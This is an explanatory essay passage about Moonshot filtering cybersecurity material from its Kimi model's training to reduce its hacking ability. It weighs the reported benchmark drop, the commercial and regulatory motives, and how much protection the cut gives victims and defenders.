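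Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from Kimi's training text and reinforcement learning exercises. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Kimi scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these precautions. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) calls Moonshot's account of the removal frank and unusual for a model launch.

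In the strictness model, even a small β can justify a precaution that loses hardly any business, and Moonshot's cut may have been one. The company's β should be low, because users can do what they like with the weights and a victim would struggle to make it pay. But Moonshot says the model kept its general programming skills, which matter to far more customers than the ability to write exploits.

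Moonshot said it curbed its new Kimi model's hacking ability because it didn't want to publish weights that would extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the decision came amid growing fears that AI would make cyberattacks easier. A good safety record could also help Moonshot sell to cautious businesses.

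Another possible reason is regulation. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting the export of tools that find software flaws automatically. Moonshot may have known that rules were coming, and a model with weaker hacking skills would be easier to defend to officials. The published proposal itself can't have caused the decision, because Moonshot must have filtered its training data well before then.

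Whatever the motive, the cut gives potential victims only limited protection. An attacker whose tool works 81% of the time instead of 90.5% can often try again. Even with the cut, the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro gave criminals a better free hacking tool than the Moonshot model it replaced. The cut also affects defenders who use the model to look for flaws in their own software, and they can't be exempted from it as they could be from a filter.
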